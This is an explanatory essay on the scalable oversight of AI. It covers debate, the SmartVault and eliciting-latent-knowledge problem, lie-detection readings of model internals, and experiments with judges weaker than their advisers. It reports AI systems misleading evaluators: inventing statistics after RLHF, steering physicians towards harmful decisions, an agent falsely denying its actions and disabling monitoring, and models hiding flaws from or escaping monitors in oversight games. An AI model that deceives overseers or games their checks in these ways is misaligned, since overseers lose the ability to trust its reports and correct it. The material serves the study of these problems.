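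In a tenth-century debate about whether a bar of gold-plated tungsten is solid gold, the swindler could argue that no other metal is as dense as gold, and the judge would confidently accept this. An honest opponent might fail to convince the judge that tungsten exists, but could tell them to saw the bar in half. Debate therefore has an advantage over a single adviser, because the opponent can suggest a test that the judge would not have thought of.

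The advantage of debate depends on a test that the judge can carry out before deciding. An opponent may be right that a lining will turn poisonous in ten years, but the engineers still have to judge the chemistry. Irving and colleagues likewise observe that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters also choose which true things to mention, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a correct verdict does not determine what else the overseer comes to believe.

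Even small questions can require great precision from the judge. In some of the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest final disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and combining them did not produce a reliable verdict.

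More checks can make up for some human error. As in the conference schedule example, let c be the smallest probability that the overseer carries out a check correctly, and let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. Under Zhang and colleagues' general limit, a false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If c is 0.8 and q is one eighth, the limit is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3. If this limit holds for every check, regardless of what happened in earlier ones, a false claim passes ten checks with probability at most 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

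An average miss rate of 0.3 would not be enough. Suppose 30 percent of errors are of a kind the overseer never notices, and the overseer always notices the rest. The average after one check is still 0.3, but further checks catch nothing new.

| How the overseer fails | False claims that pass one check | False claims that pass ten |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 30% on each check, whatever came before | 30% | 0.0006% |
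| Never notices 30% of errors, always notices the rest | 30% | 30% |
| Is blind to this particular error | 100% | 100% |

An AI that knows which errors an overseer never notices would use those errors, so the overseer would be in the last row. An overseer's good record of catching ordinary mistakes is therefore poor evidence of how it would do against a hostile AI. Zhang and colleagues require the limit to hold after every possible conversation and do not accept an average over people or tasks as evidence that it does.

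Extra checks also give an overseer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI answers honestly and the overseer carries out each check correctly 80 percent of the time, the theorem guarantees only a 0.8^10, or 11 percent, chance that a true claim will pass ten checks. At 99 percent accuracy, the guaranteed chance rises to 90 percent.

Smaller checks may help people reach that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify a claimed product of two large tables of numbers. A reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, or multiply both sides of the claim by a random column of numbers and see whether the results match. Each random test detects a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less arithmetic. Given the same total effort and assumed figures for human reliability, five random tests catch more false claims than redoing the multiplication, but accept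 slightly fewer true ones.

| | Redo the multiplication | Five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Lowest chance of accepting a correct product | 93.8% | 91.1% |

The algebra guarantees how often the random test detects an error, but it doesn't guarantee that people will do the arithmetic correctly. Zhang and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether people can reliably perform the proposed checks.

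## A vault whose cameras can be deceived

Careful checking does not protect overseers whose evidence is false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that no person knows how to work them all. An AI runs the building while the owners watch the diamond through a camera.

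The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the latest video and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the AI carried them out.
2. A second program, which has learned from people's ratings of such videos, rates how good the forecast looks.
3. A search program repeats this for many sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

The owners can judge a video even when the actions behind it are too complicated to follow. But the search selects plans that produce a good video, and a plan can do that without keeping the diamond safe. One plan might stop a thief at the door, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a glass copy in its place. The video shows what looks like a diamond on its pedestal either way, so both plans get the same rating.

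More sensors would help for a while. Several cameras could watch each other, and someone could walk in and look. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might fool every sensor at once, or overpower the visitor and forge the visitor's report. They also want to avoid a world where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

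Point 19 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a general version of this problem. Developers calculate an AI's training score from sensor readings and human ratings. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to use such scores to give an AI goals about an object in the world rather than about readings of that object. He writes that nobody knows a formula for rating webcam images that guarantees a good rating means the people outside the picture are safe. Any image could also come from a world that is deadly.

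Any fixed set of sensors can be deceived in some possible world, but a given AI may be unable to bring such a world about. A scale under the pedestal would stop a thief whose glass copy is too light, but not one who had matched the weight. Sensors therefore do constrain an AI, though a clever enough one can overcome them.

### Two kinds of reporter

The missing information may already be inside the AI. If a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor has to take the photograph into account to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond. Developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. If the owners ask whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal and the reporter answers no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. Christiano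 and colleagues call the problem of training an honest reporter "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

The predictor may not compute everything the owners want to know. If a thief replaces the camera's signal with an old recording, the predictor can forecast the video without computing where the diamond went. It would still have to represent the recording, so the owners should ask about the camera as well as the diamond.

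The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can see what happened, and reward the reporter for correct answers. Some cases could include clumsy tampering. Developers would hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

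| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gives up and leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph whose edge is visible | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect false image | No | Yes | No |

People can label a case correctly only if they can tell what happened, and in those cases the two reporters agree. Correct labels therefore give no reason to prefer the translator, and mistaken ones favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and glare on the lens fools them in ten. The translator's answers will differ from those ten labels, while the simulator can learn how glare misleads people and match all 1,000. If training produces a human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool people.

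### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that produces an honest reporter however training shapes the AI internally. They test each idea by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails. A failure counts only if it is clear, meaning that the AI understands the question, knows the answer and still gives a wrong one.

The first remedy is to get correct labels for cases that fool people. One person operates the vault, tries to trick others who are watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a viewer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer will disagree with the operator's label.

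The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels, because one person could recognise a trick that another devised. But it fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more, perhaps through debate, but the predictor might still learn things that take far more computing power to explain than to learn.

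The second remedy is to prefer the simpler reporter. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about everything they see. A direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, which links each human concept to the predictor's internal calculations. If developers penalise complexity, training should produce the translator.

However, the human model stays the same size while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator needs a million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With a small predictor, the dictionary might need only 10,000, so the penalty favours the translator. A much larger predictor might describe the vault as atoms or physical fields, and picking out "the diamond" could then take ten million parameters, so the penalty would favour the simulator. These figures are invented, but they show how a method could work in every early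 test and then fail as the AI became more capable.

The third remedy relies on the fact that the predictor must calculate what happens in the vault before it can calculate what the camera will show. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, whereas a human simulator needs the finished video. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind each answer, including the predictor's.

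Christiano and colleagues respond with the example of a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the thief controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still take it. A dishonest reporter can stop calculating at that point and answer that the diamond is safe, but an honest one must also work out whether the thief will take it, so it receives the larger penalty.

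None of the methods in their report survives this kind of test. Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, and he and his coauthors saw no sign of an insurmountable obstacle. Their counterexamples show only that the methods could fail. A real network might well become an honest reporter under one of them, but nobody could guarantee it in advance.

### What training on behaviour can guarantee

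Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. Suppose somebody asks an AI for the value of Y, and the AI has observed o. They call the answer y honest if the AI considers no other value more probable:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

The probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. An answer is truthful if it is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. If developers could always recognise the truth, they could therefore train for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

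Two further theorems deal with an evaluator, human or automatic, who cannot always recognise the truth:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally gives the answers the evaluator believes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the AI may still learn to give the answers the evaluator believes. This applies to any training method that has no preference among AIs that perform equally well in training.

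One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, they don't determine whether the AI has learned to recognise correct code or code that the engineer would approve. If it has learned the latter, it will approve code with flaws that the engineer would miss.

The first theorem follows almost directly from the definition of optimal performance, since an AI that agrees with the evaluator as often as possible has to copy the evaluator's mistakes. A real network that falls short of the optimum might not copy them. The second theorem establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a dishonest AI is possible, but not how likely one is. It also doesn't apply to methods that prefer one kind of AI for reasons other than its behaviour, such as the penalty for complexity. It is still a strong result against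 the hope that good labels alone are enough.

A human simulator can mislead its owners without wanting anything. In point 31 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that does have a reason to mislead, and argues that people cannot learn from its behaviour anything it wants to hide, including how intelligent it is. If such an AI understood its situation, it could answer like a direct translator whenever it expected to be checked.

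OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A model may also suspect that it is being tested. This suspicion doesn't necessarily change its behavior, so researchers need to know what effect, if any, it has on the model's choices.

Anthropic has tried to find out whether its models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a network's internal states went through records of safety tests, and a judge scored how far those states affected what the model did. In 43 percent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects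 that the company barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can tell how accurate the readings are either, because nobody has an independent record of what the model believed.

### Reading knowledge from inside a model

Other researchers have measured the accuracy of such readings by asking questions whose answers they already know. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a method from forensic science, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the one the suspect recognises. Dingeto gives a language model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal states to identify the answer it recognises as correct.

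Across eight models, the method found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, of between 0.70 and 0.87. Guessing would score 0.25, and questions whose answers the models did not know scored between 0.28 and 0.40. The readings stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but dropped to the level of an unknown question after researchers removed the knowledge from the model. The method can therefore help to show whether a model that doesn't answer is withholding what it knows.

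Even at the best of these scores, roughly one answer in eight is wrong. The method also works only if someone includes the right answer among the options. A tenth-century examiner asking what was under the gold plating would have listed lead, copper and silver. No reading could have picked out tungsten, because it had not been discovered and so would not have been on the list.

*MechELK* (2026) tests three openly available models using a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features. It uses 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and 1,200 factual questions for models that researchers had trained to answer wrongly while retaining the right answers internally. It measures accuracy by how often the answer it extracts matches the known one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) sets up a game in which one model has a secret that it does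 not state, and another model, the auditor, has to guess it. Some of the auditor's methods use only conversation, while others use the first model's internal states.

Models whose dishonesty was not created for an experiment make a more realistic test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries to get the truth from censored models, which avoid or misstate certain facts. Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 percent for honesty in ordinary conversation. When the researchers gave it a text to continue instead of a question to answer, its score rose to 62.9 percent, and the share of its responses that contained lies fell from 36.6 to 16.9 percent. An uncensored model from OpenAI scored 94 percent for honesty. Changing the form of the request closed well under half of the gap with the uncensored model, even though the censored models presumably had no plan to resist.

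All these tests need an answer key, so none of them includes facts that the overseers could not check. The same limitation makes the two kinds of reporter look alike. On a question that well-informed people can answer, what the model represents as true will match what it predicts informed people would believe, so a method could score 100 percent and still be reading the wrong one. Researchers could learn more from facts that nobody knows yet but somebody will soon measure, such as the result of an experiment in progress. The measurement would provide ground truth for the test, but this would not work for claims that take decades to settle.

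Another approach is to train the model to report honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on answers for evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each evaluator is. Users then ask the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This makes ingenious use of poor labels, since the model may learn how answers should change as evaluators improve. But no ideal evaluator exists to supply examples, so developers again rely on the model to extend the pattern as they hope. It could instead learn to answer for the best human evaluator, who does not know the secret about the transistors either.

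### What an honest reporter would settle

If the method worked, it would defeat much of the argument from misinformation. The engineers at the water company could ask whether the new pipe lining will poison anyone within ten years. If the AI knows it will, an honest reporter would answer yes and the engineers would reject the lining, even though they understand the chemistry no better than before. Premise 4, that overseers cannot tell true from false on matters they do not understand, would then be false for any question the AI can answer and the overseers can ask. Unlike a proof checker, the reporter would not need a formal model of the pipes.

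An honest reporter can reveal only what the AI knows. If an AI had designed refrigerators in the 1930s without working out what their refrigerants do to ozone, its reporter could not have warned anyone. The damage would have been an accident. A misaligned AI could not have used it to steer people, because an AI cannot plan around a harm it has not foreseen.

Someone also has to think of the right question, and the house buyer who never thinks of flooding won't ask about the cellar. A broad question, such as whether the buyer would regret the purchase, would cover the cellar but would also require the AI to judge what people would regret. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to concrete questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argue that these may be enough to use a powerful AI safely.

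Even concrete questions assume that human concepts correspond to something in the AI's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a predictor whose calculations are so unlike human concepts that nobody can describe the difference clearly. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems and ask what an honest answer would mean if the question refers to nothing in the AI's model. The problem seems less serious for diamonds than for regret. An AI that can predict what people will say about diamonds must somehow connect the word to its own calculations, though a human simulator would use the same connection.

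### Whether the reading would survive a more capable AI

A proof checker is just as reliable when a superintelligence writes the proof. No known method for reading an AI's knowledge has this property, although Christiano and colleagues set out to find one. A more capable AI knows more and so has more to report, but it is harder to learn how its calculations correspond to human concepts. It also has more ways to use facts that no human evaluator knows.

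Many developers use a related method, in which one AI monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening in the newest models, some faster than expected. Reading a model's internal states might keep working for longer, since a model has less control over them than over its words, but published tests have mostly used small, open models that were not trying to defeat the readings.

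Optimizing against a check can also make it less reliable. Point 27 of *AGI Ruin* warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. The SmartVault's search program could have the same effect without any further training. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the search considers a million harmful plans, about 1,000 will pass, and the program may choose one of them because its video looks best.

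Developers could keep the reporter out of the search and use it only once, to check the plan the search chose. In this example, a harmful plan would then have a one in 1,000 chance of passing, as long as the search had not favoured the kind of plan the reporter misses. A misaligned AI that understood the reporter could deliberately choose such a plan, and the one-in-1,000 figure would no longer apply.

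## Experiments with judges who know less than the adviser

Overseers who cannot reliably read what an AI knows have to judge its advice. Researchers can measure how often such judges go wrong by asking questions whose answers the researchers already know. They have no superintelligent adviser to test, so they create a smaller gap between adviser and judge, for example by letting only the adviser read a document or by giving the judge only a few minutes.

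In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to help with difficult tasks. Participants did substantially better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot did alone. This early result was encouraging, but the chatbot had no incentive to mislead them.

### Training on human approval

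Developers often train a language model by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. People judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

For reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers about a long passage, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. For programming, ten students experienced in the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

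| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the trained model invented statistics and picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

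Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers instead of approved ones, it became more accurate and misled people far less. An AI can therefore learn to mislead its overseers without any hostile aim, because getting their approval is easier than answering correctly. However, the models were small, and the evaluators' main limitation was time. The reference answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit.

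The study also tested a method of detecting faulty programs from a model's internal states. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study. Success against dishonesty created for an experiment may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect misleading answers that arise by accident.

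### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser normally has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human advisers who had read a text argued in front of judges who had not. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one adviser. A single dishonest adviser fooled them 40 percent of the time. According to the paper, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

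*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advisers with language models. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
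| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing advisers | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. AI judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. In the debates, persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This is some of the best evidence that an oversight method can improve as advisers become more capable.

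But the advisers could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could trust those. The paper acknowledges that without this program, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story and the judge could not have found out. The experiment therefore supports debate where judges can check some of the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence for debate where they can't check any.

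Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models as judges on nine tasks. Most of the judges were weaker than the advisers. On the reading tasks, the advisers could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but on the mathematics and science questions they had no such text. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every task. On the questions without a hidden text, however, the weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when answering alone. On the reading tasks, judges did better when given the text than with any adviser.

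Beating a single adviser who must lie half the time is also a low standard, so Kenton and colleagues separately examined cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, a single adviser was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Judges were much better at noticing the adviser's mistakes when an opponent challenged it, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops the requirement to lie and still finds an advantage for debate.

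A newer experiment used stronger advisers and many more judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. A debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With only one adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

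Debate therefore corrected many false beliefs, but the judges' final accuracy was only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did far worse than the judges who were given verified quotations from a story. This may be largely because they had no evidence they could check, though the questions and participants also differed.

The results were mixed for AI judges, which a company might use to supervise AI cheaply. After reading debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

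### Committees and AI assistants

The AI-box games left open whether a committee would resist better than a lone gatekeeper. Carro and colleagues found some support for committees, provided the members voted separately. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

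Discussing a debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent among people who discussed it in small groups, and from 54.3 to 57.1 percent among people who discussed it with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the answers. The extra help from AI is of limited use when judges still cannot tell which system is right.

Discussion can lead AI judges away from the correct answer. When three copies of one model disagreed, a lone judge that was right gave up the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge that was wrong adopted it 17.7 percent of the time. With a mixture of models, a lone judge that was right gave up the correct answer 18.7 percent of the time, and one that was wrong adopted it 25.8 percent of the time. An overseer who relies on several AI judges should therefore prefer judges that are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

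### Experts who trust their adviser

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries on cases from neurocritical care, a field in which they all worked. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

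| Physicians' decisions | Helpful AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful | 2% | 49% |

With the hostile AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering, and experience gave no clear protection.

This is the worst result for overseers in any of these experiments, because the judges were specialists and the adviser was far from superintelligent. It doesn't show that the physicians were unable to tell good advice from bad, which premise 4 requires. Other experts had agreed on the right answers, so people in the field could work them out. The physicians did not know the AI might be hostile, and nobody argued the other side. An overseer who expected deception and had a second adviser would probably do better, but the experiment did not measure by how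 much.

An adviser can also steer experts without lying. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to estimate the benefits of a fictional programme for farmers. The analysis involved four choices between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

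The analysts went along with the agent 86 percent of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated its arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Since either option was reasonable, following the agent was not an error. But a misaligned AI could use the same deference to push many small decisions in one direction, and fact-checkers would find nothing wrong. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, which is a weakness of the study.

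People may also stop recognising when they don't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

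This is a problem for a rule that overseers should reject any output they cannot check, because they must first notice that they cannot check it. Their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right after a debate. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence, they retained about two thirds of the questions and accuracy rose to 94 percent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about Covid-19, a single adviser made some judges more confident while they remained wrong, and debate did this much less.

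Careful checking also takes time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals doing a data science task. Those who delegated more of the work to an AI agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less.

### Chess with lying advisers

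*Deception Chess*, a series of games on LessWrong, comes closer to the argument from misinformation. A weak player faces a computer opponent and takes advice from three stronger players. One adviser is honest and the other two are trying to make the player lose, but the player does not know which is which.

The design requires three levels of skill. The opponent should reliably beat the weak player, and the advisers should reliably beat the opponent. The weak player can then win by following the honest adviser but probably not by playing alone, so the advice is valuable and refusing all of it doesn't solve the problem. The advisers may explain their suggestions, but a strong player can justify a bad move with a line of play that the weak player cannot follow. The game reproduces the first four premises of the argument on a small scale.

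The weak player has an advantage over a real overseer because a bad move often loses a piece within a few turns, which gives the player a reason to distrust whoever suggested it. The water company would get no such warning about its pipe lining for ten years. But the player also has a disadvantage, because most legal moves in a typical position are bad and a single serious mistake can lose the game.

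People have played too few of these games to estimate how often the liars succeed. Even if a weak player lost three games out of three, the true rate of losing could be as low as about 30 percent. In a faster version, the player would see one position where strong players agree on the best move, hear the advisers argue about it, and then go on to another. That could produce hundreds of judgments, but the player would no longer have to play on from the positions that earlier advice led to.

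### How success changes with the skill gap

Most of these experiments test only one or two sizes of gap between judge and adviser. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how an overseer's success changes as the gap grows. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini.

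They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning. That chance falls to 24 percent if the Houdini leads by 200 points and to 9 percent if it leads by 400.

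Each model has a general rating from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues also calculated a rating for each model in each role of each game, using matches between every pair of models. They then examined how much a higher general rating improved a model's rating in the game.

They expected a curve with three parts when a model's rating in a game is plotted against its general rating. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that, its rating in the game rises with its general rating. Once it plays perfectly, further intelligence doesn't raise its rating in the game. They found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, where models wrote programs to play for them.

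The four oversight games were:

- **Mafia**, in which a group talks among itself to identify a secret enemy.
- **Debate**, with the judge as the Guard and the debaters as Houdinis.
- **Backdoor Code**, in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- **Wargames**, in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

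The last column of the table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the initial overseer's.

| Game | Effect of more general ability on the Guard | Effect on the Houdini | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
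| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimated figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent. The figures for the other games are much lower, but a player who acted at random in those games would almost never win.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better at hiding flaws mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. Among programs that worked, a more capable model's flaws were no harder to spot, which makes the results less alarming than they look. But the flaws were simple and a person could often see them, so this finding may not hold for a model that is better at concealment.

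### Overseeing in steps

People could try to split a large gap into smaller ones by having a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. The estimates at 400 points already assume the best number of steps.

Suppose the strongest AI's general rating is 800 points above the trusted overseer's, and each point of general rating adds one point to a side's rating in the game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 800 points when the two sides have equal general ratings. The two are then evenly matched in the game, and direct oversight succeeds half the time.

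With one intermediate AI, the overseer leads by 400 points at each of two steps, so it has a 91 percent chance of succeeding at each step and an 83 percent chance of succeeding at both. With four steps, the chance of succeeding at every step rises to 88 percent. But if the game favours neither side, direct oversight succeeds about 1 percent of the time, and adding an intermediate AI lowers that chance slightly.

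The calculation assumes that each successful check gives people an AI they can trust to do the next check, and that failures at different steps are independent. If a misaligned AI gets through, it becomes an overseer and may deliberately let another misaligned AI through. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another.

### Beyond the measured gaps

The success rates at a 400-point gap are projections. The tested models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest observed gap was 274 points. The models also dated from early 2025 or before. They were following instructions to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently.

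The estimated success rates fall as the gap grows, but they can't show whether an overseer's chance ever reaches zero, because the Elo formula gives a positive chance at every gap (one in 100,000 at 2,000 points). They also can't show that success must keep falling. The projections assume that the Houdini's rating never levels off, but in the counting game it did. If a real task has a similar ceiling, extra intelligence beyond it would not help a misaligned AI.

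Even a high success rate in these experiments doesn't show how judges would do on questions that depend on facts no human expert knows. The human judges who reached 88 percent in debates knew less than their advisers only because they hadn't read a few thousand words of fiction, and anyone who read the story could find the answer. The physicians' cases also had answers that other specialists could agree on.

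Even a very reliable method can fail if people have to use it often. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which oversight is tested repeatedly and one failure means permanent loss of control. If each test has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of no failures drops below half after 69 tests. This assumes that the risk stays the same each time, but each new AI would probably be more capable than the last.
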